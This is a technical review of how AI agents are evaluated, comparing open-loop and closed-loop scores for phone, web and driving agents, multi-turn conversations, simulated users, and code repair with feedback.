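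*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' success on AndroidWorld with their open-loop step accuracy, averaged over five collections of recorded phone tasks.

| Model | Open-loop step accuracy (%) | AndroidWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 67.0 |
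| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 52.0 |

Step accuracy accounts for about half the variation in AndroidWorld success (R² = 0.48). It misranks the two models at the bottom, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B leads Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking by two points in open loop but completes only a quarter as many AndroidWorld tasks. At the top, three models with step accuracies from 65% to 74% are practically tied on AndroidWorld.

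Format is not the only difference between the two tests. The recorded tasks cover different apps, many of them Chinese, from those in AndroidWorld, and a model might be better at one set of tasks than the other. But it is hard to explain a 39-point difference between two models that perform similarly in open loop by the choice of tasks alone.

Part of the explanation may be that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts. Qu and colleagues found that such reasoning often lowers open-loop accuracy, even between versions of the same model with and without it. Reasoning spread the model's choices over a wider range of actions. With one attempt per step, the reasoning version matched the recording less often, but with eight attempts it was more likely to match at least once. Some of the extra actions were presumably valid alternatives and others mistakes, but step accuracy penalises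 both equally.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found the opposite in *UItron*. They recorded 109 tasks in popular Chinese apps, 545 steps in all, and later ran 86 of them in closed loop on real phones. All three models they tested both ways completed more tasks in closed loop.

| Model | Open-loop step accuracy (%) | Predicted task success, *p*⁵ (%) | Open-loop task success (%) | Closed-loop task success (%) |
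|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 28 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 39 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 42 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

The tasks averaged five steps, so the third column predicts task success by raising each model's step accuracy to the fifth power, which assumes that mistakes are independent. The prediction is within six points of the open-loop task success for these models and for two others that Zeng and colleagues tested only in open loop. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for short tasks, although it could easily fail for longer ones.

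Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher closed-loop scores to the agents' freedom to explore and recover from errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. They left out tasks that caused login problems or other failures, and these may have been harder than average. GPT-4o judged closed-loop success from the record of each run, and it may have been lenient. The two UItron models also had extra training in the closed-loop test that they lacked in the open-loop one. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had no such difference in training and gained the most, 9.6 points, but on about a hundred tasks a gain of that size could be luck.

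These results are compatible with those of Qu and colleagues. Even in Zeng and colleagues' data, every model's closed-loop success is far below its step accuracy, and higher only than the share of tasks on which the model matched every recorded step. Whether offline scores are higher or lower than online scores can therefore depend on which offline score the researchers used.

### Letting the model keep its own history

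Open-loop tests usually have another fault, unrelated to the grader. At each step, the model sees a history containing only the expert's actions. In the receipt task, an agent that has read the picture can note that a monitor stand cost $33.22 and use the note several screens later, when it types the entry. In an ordinary open-loop test, the model's note is missing from the history, so the model has to type a price it can no longer see.

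Semi-online evaluation is meant to fix this without running the apps. The model's history includes its own earlier actions and reasoning. But the screens still come from the recording and never depend on what the model did, so the test remains static in the main respect.

There are two versions of this test. Lu and colleagues' version stops at the model's first action that doesn't match the recording. The score combines the average share of each task completed before that point with the share of tasks completed in full. A model that makes a mistake now loses credit for all the remaining steps, as it would in a closed loop without recovery. Qu and colleagues' version continues after a mismatch. It adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history when the action matches the recording, and otherwise substitutes the expert's action.

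Lu and colleagues report an R² of 0.934 between their semi-online score and AndroidWorld success, against 0.470 for step accuracy on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded Android tasks, and 0.398 for a second collection, GUI Odyssey. An R² of 0.934 would leave little need to run AndroidWorld itself if it held in general, but it seems to depend on which models are included. Their results include nine models and training variants with scores on AndroidControl, the semi-online test and AndroidWorld. Across these nine, R² is about 0.7 for the semi-online score and 0.5 for step accuracy. Five of the nine started from the same base model, so the nine provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

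Qu and colleagues found a smaller improvement in R², from 0.48 to 0.62. Their method ranks Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking correctly, but the models' scores of 55.9% and 57.7% are much closer than their AndroidWorld scores of 13% and 52%. The improvement also disappears without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, when R² is 0.67 for ordinary step accuracy and 0.65 for the semi-online version. With so few models, the results suggest only that semi-online scores are probably somewhat better predictors. Qu and colleagues describe their method as an approximation, not a substitute for closed-loop testing.

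There is better evidence that the history itself matters. Qu and colleagues replaced varying amounts of the expert's history with successful steps from one model's own runs. The model, GUI-Owl-7B, chose the right next action more often as they replaced more of the history, and replacing recent steps helped more than replacing early ones. The improvement was mainly on steps where the model had been unreliable, many of which required it to combine information from several earlier screens. On steps it already handled well, its own history sometimes made it slightly worse.

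Lu and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion, and they show a problem like the one Ross and Bagnell described. Lu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same recordings with two forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions. With the expert's history, step accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but success on AndroidWorld rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%. With the model's own history, the two figures reached 66.8% and 30.4%. The second method also rewarded actions for their effect on later steps, so its better results cannot be credited to the history alone. Still, a developer who looked only at step accuracy would have thought the first method a success.

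Neither semi-online method shows the model a screen outside the expert's path, so neither can test whether the model would recover from a mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention two phone benchmarks, ColorBench and MobiFlow, that store a network of app screens and the actions that connect them, which allows more than one valid route. The stored network still lacks the changing content of a live app.

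### Models that have learned from the recordings

Recorded paths may also favour models trained on similar recordings, as an early comparison of web agents suggests. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) ran 90 tasks from Mind2Web, the collection of recorded websites, both against the recordings and on the live sites. FLAN-T5-XL, a fairly small model, had been trained on other Mind2Web recordings, while GPT-4 and GPT-4V, a version that can read screenshots, were given only a prompt.

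| Agent | Closed loop (%) | Open loop, every step matches (%) | Open loop, one mismatch allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with a person carrying out its clicks | 51.1 | 13.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4V | 37.8 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9 | 4.4 | 24.4 |

GPT-4V matched every step of the recording on only 3 tasks but completed 34 on the live sites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the recording containing only one of the many valid ways to do most web tasks. The strict score is also not much use for comparing models, because most of them score close to zero. Allowing one mismatch spreads the scores out but ranks the models in the wrong order. FLAN-T5-XL then scores twice as high as GPT-4V on the recordings, but only about a quarter as high on the live sites.

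The reversal between FLAN-T5-XL and the text-only GPT-4 is much less certain, with 8 live successes against 12. Besides adding the loop, the researchers changed the dates in time-sensitive tasks, replaced tasks that no longer worked, and had a person watch each live run and judge whether it succeeded. None of these other changes seems likely to explain GPT-4V's gain of more than 30 points.

*WebCanvas* (2024) contains a similar comparison on 40 Mind2Web tasks. MindAct, a model trained on the recordings, chose the right action on 44.3% of steps in open loop, ahead of GPT-4 with 28.4% and GPT-3.5 with 15.5%. On the live sites MindAct came last, completing 25.5% of the required stages, against 35.4% for GPT-3.5 and 41.1% for GPT-4. The scoring rule also differed, because the live test gave credit for reaching certain intermediate states by any route. The live test took place a year after the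 recordings, so MindAct may have done worse partly because the websites had changed.

In both experiments, the specialised model had probably learned how the people in the recordings tended to act. This helps it predict an expert's next click, while a general model that would have completed the task another way gets no credit. The models are too old for their scores to be used to judge current ones, but the mechanism does not depend on their age. A developer who trains an agent on recordings and then tests it on more recordings from the same source should expect a score that overstates the agent's ability.

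### Driving

Researchers on self-driving cars met the same problem earlier and have gone further in dealing with it. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Felipe Codevilla and colleagues trained dozens of models to steer from camera images. They compared each model's error in predicting the recorded steering with how well it drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. Prediction error was an unreliable guide to driving ability. Two models with the same average error could drive very differently, because the average doesn't show when the errors occur. A car can make many tiny errors on a straight road without harm, but one large error at a junction may put it on the pavement.

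They also found that the agreement improved when open-loop tests measured absolute error instead of squared error and included images from side-facing cameras. These images look like the view from a car that has drifted off course. A well-driven recording contains few such views, but a driving model has to cope with them as soon as it makes a mistake.

The sharpest contrast comes from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023). It uses nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, in which a planner proposes where the car should go over the next several seconds. The open-loop score measures how close the plan is to what the human driver did. In the closed-loop version, a simulator moves the car according to the plan, the planner produces a new plan a moment later, and the benchmark scores safety, progress and comfort. The figures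 below are scores out of 100 from simulations in which the other cars react.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates several options and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, a combination of the last two | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open receives only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion. It had the best open-loop score of the four despite having no information about other vehicles. Human drivers usually continue along the lane at about their present speed, so predicting that they will do so is usually accurate, but it is of little use when a lorry has stopped in front. IDM, a decades-old rule that takes account of the car ahead, drove far better than PDM-Open even though it was far worse at imitating the human driver.

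PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a neural network to adjust the rest. This doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but left the closed-loop score unchanged. The later part of a plan hardly matters in closed loop, because the planner replaces it before the car gets there. A team that optimised only for the open-loop score could therefore spend a long time on changes that don't improve the driving.

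A plausible remedy is to keep the fixed input but stop comparing the output with a recording. Dauner and colleagues did this in NAVSIM, a benchmark released in 2024. The planner sees one recorded moment and returns a plan for the next four seconds. A simple simulator then drives the car along that plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. It checks whether the car collides or leaves the road, and measures progress and comfort. The test is static because the planner receives no new observations, but a plan that differs from the human driver's can still get full marks if it is safe and makes progress. These scores agreed better with closed-loop results than distance from the human driver's path did.

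NAVSIM thus avoids most unfair rejections of valid alternatives, but four seconds is too short for the planner's mistakes to build up, and it never has to correct them. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Wei Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage to address this. Before the test, the researchers reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and generate images from positions the recorded car never occupied, such as slightly to one side or at a different angle. The planner first plans from the real image, as in NAVSIM, and then from the generated ones. The generated views closest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most towards the score. A planner that drifts towards the kerb is therefore tested on whether it can steer back.

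With this addition, R² between the static score and closed-loop simulation was 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. The gain is modest. But the comparison is more informative than the ones for phones, because the researchers addressed the lack of recovery directly instead of changing only the model's history. The method works because a car's likely mistakes, such as being slightly too far left, too fast or at the wrong angle, are easy to anticipate. A phone agent can go wrong by opening any of hundreds of apps and menus, so preparing a screen for every possible mistake would be much harder. The closed-loop scores in these driving studies come from simulators, so they don't show how well the same planners would do on a real road.

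## Keeping track of state over many turns with users who answer

State tracking means keeping an accurate picture of the environment while the agent's own actions, and other people's, change it. An agent that serves a customer has to work out the current state from earlier messages and tool results, some of which may be out of date, whereas the planners in the driving tests get a fresh view of the road at every moment. State tracking differs from long-context reading, where a model finds and combines facts in a text that may be long but doesn't change.

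Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight, then to upgrade a seat for $120, but only if the account's travel credit covers it.

| Step | Event | Actual credit | Credit the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the account | $200 | $200 |
| 2 | The agent moves the flight, which costs $150 of credit | $50 | $200 |
| 3 | The customer asks for the upgrade | $50 | $200 |
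| 4 | The agent buys the upgrade, and the other $70 goes on the customer's card | $0 | $80 |

An agent with a perfect memory of the conversation could make this mistake, because the lookup did return $200. The agent had to subtract the $150 it had just spent. If the customer's husband had also been spending the credit through the airline's app, the agent would have needed a second lookup to get the right balance.

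### The same instructions, all at once or in pieces

The best-known experiment on long conversations, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can combine requirements that arrive one at a time. This is simpler than keeping track of facts that change, which the experiment mostly leaves out. The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing static tests. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solve arithmetic problems, describe tables and summarise documents.

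They then split each instruction into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rates and the target in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so a model that asked a good question could get the relevant piece sooner.

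Each of 15 models received the original instruction in one message, the pieces over several messages, and, as a control for the rewording, all the pieces rejoined as a list in one message. Models kept about 95% of their original score on the rejoined list, so the rewording alone did little harm. In conversation they kept an average of only 61%. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 97% to 73% on Python. Weak and strong models lost similar shares of their scores. In a smaller experiment with two models, scores dropped even when the instruction was split into just two pieces.

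The grading here favoured the conversations, so stricter grading does not explain the gap, as it largely does on some other interactive tests. Laban and colleagues note in the version published in 2026 that a model could answer after every message in a conversation and got credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt when given the full instruction.

Laban and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from lost consistency, and less from lost ability. They ran every instruction ten times in each format. They define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, roughly its score on a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. From the full to the split format, aptitude fell by 16% (15% in the published version), while unreliability rose by 112%.

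Aptitude and consistency are hard to separate here because four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, so each run scores 100 or 0. On such a task, a model that succeeds in nine runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, and so does a model that succeeds in two out of ten. A large fall in the success rate can therefore show up almost entirely as lost consistency. The figures do show that the models could still do most of the tasks some of the time. Reducing the randomness in how a model chooses its words didn't make it reliable in conversation. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 3 points on full instructions but still about 30 in conversation.

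### Why models get lost, and whether newer ones still do

Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, guess at the missing requirements and then stick to their guesses. In one test, they ended each conversation with a message that repeated every piece of the task. This raised GPT-4o's average on the four pass-or-fail tasks from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 91% when given the same list without the earlier conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering its score.

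The model's own earlier replies are an obvious possible cause of the drop in scores when instructions are split over several turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, whereas splitting the instructions had lowered them by an average of about 19. Scores on tool calls rose by 22 points, but scores on Python fell by 13, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts of the program.

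Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and 64% of these improved after at least one replacement. That figure probably overstates the benefit of replacing a reply, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and a bad conversation sometimes goes better when it is simply rerun. On 40 conversations with one model, replacements scored an average of 8 points higher than reruns without a replacement. Earlier replies thus seem to lower performance in some conversations but not to explain most of the overall drop.

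The same study repeated the original comparison on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points in conversation, Grok 4.5 lost 16, GPT-4o 19, DeepSeek V3.2 21 and Qwen3-14B 22. Grok scored highest on full instructions, but Luna lost the least. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the procedure clearly affects the size of the drop, and Luna's 14 points can't be fairly compared with the earlier figures. Within the new study, the improvement from GPT-4o to Luna is modest. Laban's team also reran its experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

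Researchers disagree about whether the drop reflects a lack of capability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that it comes from a breakdown in communication between the user and the model. Training results from Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) support this view. In *Found in Conversation*, they trained small open models to respond to split instructions the way the same models responded to full ones, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must largely have had the ability already. A score on full instructions may therefore be a fair measure of a model's capability, but it is a poor guide to how the model will perform for a customer who explains things bit by bit.

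### When the facts go out of date

A model that collected every requirement would do well on most split instructions, because later messages rarely contradict earlier ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game in which old information becomes wrong. The agent must collect three keys on a square grid and then open a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and some of those may appear incorrectly. Hazards spread from square to square. Every 25 steps, conditions can shift, changing how reliably the agent moves and how much energy it uses. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to a different place, and after 100 steps the agent's actions become less reliable.

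The agent can scan a wider area or test an unknown square, but both use energy. Like the airline agent, it must choose between trusting an old fact and looking again, but here looking again uses a limited resource. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model won on each grid size.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
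| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No model won more than half its games on any grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also conclude that the rankings are unstable, since GPT-5.2 beats GPT-5 mini on the smaller grids and loses to it on the largest. But chance could easily account for that reversal, because with 50 games, each of the four better models' scores has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points.

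It is also hard to tell how much the changing conditions contributed, because the main experiment applied all of them at once. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested some of them separately and report surprising patterns, such as GPT-5.2 winning nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps. But they ran only five games per setting, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

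GPT-5 mini scanned and tested more at the start than the other strong models, and its wins on the largest grid took 42 steps on average, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2. This fits the idea that checking early helps, although the averages cover only games the models won.

### Customers who answer and act

In τ-bench, the benchmark with the refund task, the records change and the agent also has to get information from a customer. The benchmark's check of the final database is objective but can miss policy violations. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that issues the correct refund without first getting the customer's explicit agreement still passes, even though it has broken the shop's policy.

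A shop also needs to know whether an agent that handles a request correctly today will do so tomorrow. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. It is much stricter than the older pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

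pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks four times.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

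Agent A's four runs of the second task form six possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in only one pair. A's pass^2 across the two tasks is therefore the average of 1 and 1/6, or 58%. The two agents have the same average success rate, but only A succeeded in every run of one of the tasks.

In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o scored about 61% on the retail tasks for a single run, but only about 25% when it had to solve the same task in all eight runs (pass^8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task in every run, pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and many others only sometimes or never.

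The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets the customer change the state too. In its telecom tasks, the customer has a problem such as lost mobile data. The agent can read the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to ask what the phone shows, tell the customer what to press and find out whether it worked. The simulated customer uses tools to operate a simulated phone, and the agent passes if the phone ends up in the required condition.

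Barres and colleagues also had agents solve the tasks alone, to separate the difficulty of the problem from the difficulty of working with a customer. The agent then received a written summary of the problem and all the tools, including the customer's. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower when it had to guide a customer, and o4-mini 25 points lower. The summary probably accounts for part of the difference, because it also told the agent what would count as success. Even when working alone, both models did worse on tasks that needed more actions, much as longer tasks lowered success on InteractiveBench.

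The telecom tasks were hard in 2025, when GPT-4.1 completed 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%, but the best current models complete nearly all of them. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, 2026) reran all three sets of tasks while preparing a Japanese version, and also corrected a scoring error. The table gives percentages before and after the correction.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
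| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 81.3 | 82.7 → 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 → 87.3 | 84.2 → 80.7 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 → 86.7 | 88.3 → 88.9 | 99.7 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 → 74.0 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 96.5 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 50.9 | 98.7 → 52.0 |

On the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 91% on airline tasks, 85% on retail and 99% on telecom. Given these results, the old gap between working alone and guiding a customer doesn't describe current models well. GLM-5.2 completes 98% of the telecom tasks with a customer, so it could gain at most 2 percentage points by working alone.

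The scoring error affects runs where the agent gives an empty reply or a badly formed tool call. The benchmark treats these as technical faults, retries up to three times and then leaves the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half its airline runs with an empty reply, and leaving these out put it first among the 11 models tested. The correction counts such runs as failures. The strongest models' scores hardly change, and their small shifts in either direction are probably due to chance.

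Faulty tasks matter more for the strongest models. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions don't say which of several cards to use, so the agent passes only if it picks the one in the reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 28% of runs on six airline tasks that needed repair and in 95% of runs on 41 that didn't. Those six tasks account for about two thirds of its failures across the 47, so a buyer who relied on its airline score would underestimate the model.

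### Do simulated users behave like people?

A simulated customer can also make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that if the customer gives away information too early, invents facts or ends the conversation too soon, the agent faces a different task from the intended one. When Barres and colleagues had people check conversations with a customer played by GPT-4.1, they found customer errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. They attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, because a customer who has to read the status bar with a tool is less able to make things up.

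A simulated customer that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave unlike a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer also changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, more than the gap between many of the leading models.

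*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated customers behaved more alike, offered more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. An agent that rarely has to ask for missing details or handle complaints gets an easier test of state tracking than it would with the public. Simulated and human wearers had similar success on InteractiveBench, but the human wearers had agreed to follow the assistant's instructions.

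The largest discrepancy comes from a medical trial led by the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about everyday medical problems. They asked participants to decide what kind of care they needed, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and to name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS site.

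The models named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56% when they were given the full scenarios in a prompt. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

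In the conversation transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below 95%, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Information was also lost after the model mentioned a relevant condition, because many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

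Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients played by GPT-4o. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. They were also unnaturally consistent, choosing the right care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

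More importantly, the simulation didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. If the simulated scores had matched the human scores, a line fitted to them would have had a slope of 1. The slopes for the three models were between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship remains possible. But a developer who relied on the simulated patients would have expected the models to help people much more than they did.

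The participants were imagining their symptoms, and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may not apply to a worried patient using a current model. Unlike τ-bench, the trial also measured whether people used the model's advice. A customer-service agent issues the refund itself, but a medical assistant can give the right advice and still fail because the person doesn't recognise it or act on it. For products that advise people, a test that checks only the model's messages will miss this failure, even if its simulated users are realistic.

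## Feedback from running code

A coding agent can usually find out that its program has failed by running it, whereas the models in the medical trial had no way to find out that their advice had failed. If the agent gets an error message or a wrong result, it can change the code and try again. A one-shot test grades only the first version, so it understates what such an agent can do. It can also rank two models in the wrong order if one is much better at repairing its mistakes.

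### How repairs can change a ranking

Suppose a model solves a share *p* of problems at its first attempt, and each later repair works with probability *r*. A problem stays unsolved only if the first attempt and all *k* repairs fail, so the share of problems solved is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)^*k*

Let model A have *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, and let model B have *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3.

| Repairs allowed | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
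|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 64 | 65 |
| 2 | 68 | 76 |
| 3 | 71 | 83 |

A's lead disappears after one repair, and after three B is 12 points ahead.

Something similar happened with two older models in Adnan and Kuhn's *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), which used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 121 at the first attempt and Codestral 22B solved 96. After repeated repairs, Codestral had fixed 50 of its 68 failures, for a total of 146, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had fixed 14 of its 43, for a total of 135.

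The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *r* is the same for every problem and every repair, but neither is true in practice. The problems left after each round tend to be harder. Suppose each repair works 60% of the time on half of model B's failures and never on the other half. The first repair still fixes 30% of the failures on average, but the second fixes only 17% of the remaining ones and the third only 8%. B then finishes at 73% instead of 83%, and more repairs could never take it past 75%. Attempts also depend on one another, since a model that has misread the problem may repeat the mistake in every new version.

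In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested six repair set-ups with three low-cost models, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, after which success rates levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the set-up. If *r* were constant, they would all have kept rising towards 100%.

Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. This probably overstates the loss, because their curve starts with the first-attempt success rate on all problems, while its later points cover only problems the model has already failed. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found a similar decline and suggests that stronger models fix the solvable problems early, leaving few for later attempts.

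A successful repair may also be a lucky second attempt. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that models often rewrite a program instead of correcting the faulty lines, even when they can see the tests and error messages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had the highest edit precision of the agents tested, at only about 50%.

### How much of the answer the feedback reveals

*r* depends on the feedback as well as the model. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median of a list, and its first version fails on lists with an even number of items.

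| Feedback | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or syntax error | A bracket is missing on line 3 | Why the code will not run, but not whether its answers are right |
| Visible test | For 1, 2, 3, 4 the answer should be 2.5, not 3 | The right answer for one input |
| Hidden test, result reported | One of six tests failed | That there is a mistake somewhere |
| Hidden test, used only for grading | None | Nothing |
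| Written comment | For an even number of items, average the middle two | Possibly the whole correction |

If the feedback shows a hidden test's inputs and expected outputs, the test is effectively visible. Passing it is then weaker evidence that the code is correct in general, even if the agent doesn't exploit the tests and the project's maintainers would accept the code. The value of a written comment depends on what its author knows, because someone who has read the correct solution can reveal most of it without quoting any code.

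Feedback can raise a score by adding information that the tester could have put in the original prompt. Kiecker and colleagues ran one repair tool in two versions. In one, the first prompt included the tests, and the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by an average of 5%. In the other, the model saw test results only after its first attempt failed, and the first repair increased the number nearly tenfold. Later repairs had almost the same effect in both versions. Comparing scores before and after repair in the second version would have overstated the benefit of interaction, because the gain came largely from seeing the tests.

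### Benchmarks that supply the feedback

InterCode and MINT, both from 2023, were early benchmarks for coding over several turns. InterCode returned the results of running the code, and MINT added written comments from GPT-4. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of feedback on the same tasks. It took 1,140 Python problems from an existing one-shot benchmark and gave 21 models up to ten rounds of feedback, using nine combinations of compiler errors, test results and comments. GPT-4o wrote the comments, either as a novice who mostly restated the errors or as an expert who had seen the correct solution.

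The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the models solved. The last column covers expert comments without test results.

| Model | No feedback | Some tests | All tests | Expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0 | 56.7 | 63.8 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 56.2 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 82.8 |

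Showing the models only compiler errors made almost no difference, presumably because their first version of the code nearly always compiled. Test results helped the larger models considerably, and expert comments helped every model more than test results did. The expert comments also reversed the order of the three GPT models. GPT-4 started 5 points behind GPT-4o and finished 7 points ahead. With this many problems, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

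DeepSeek-Coder gained about 2 points from test results and 48 from expert comments. It could evidently follow a correction but rarely work one out from a failed test. The gain from expert comments is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with only a computer's output. Han and colleagues checked that the comments didn't leak the solution's code, but a comment can describe the method without including any code.

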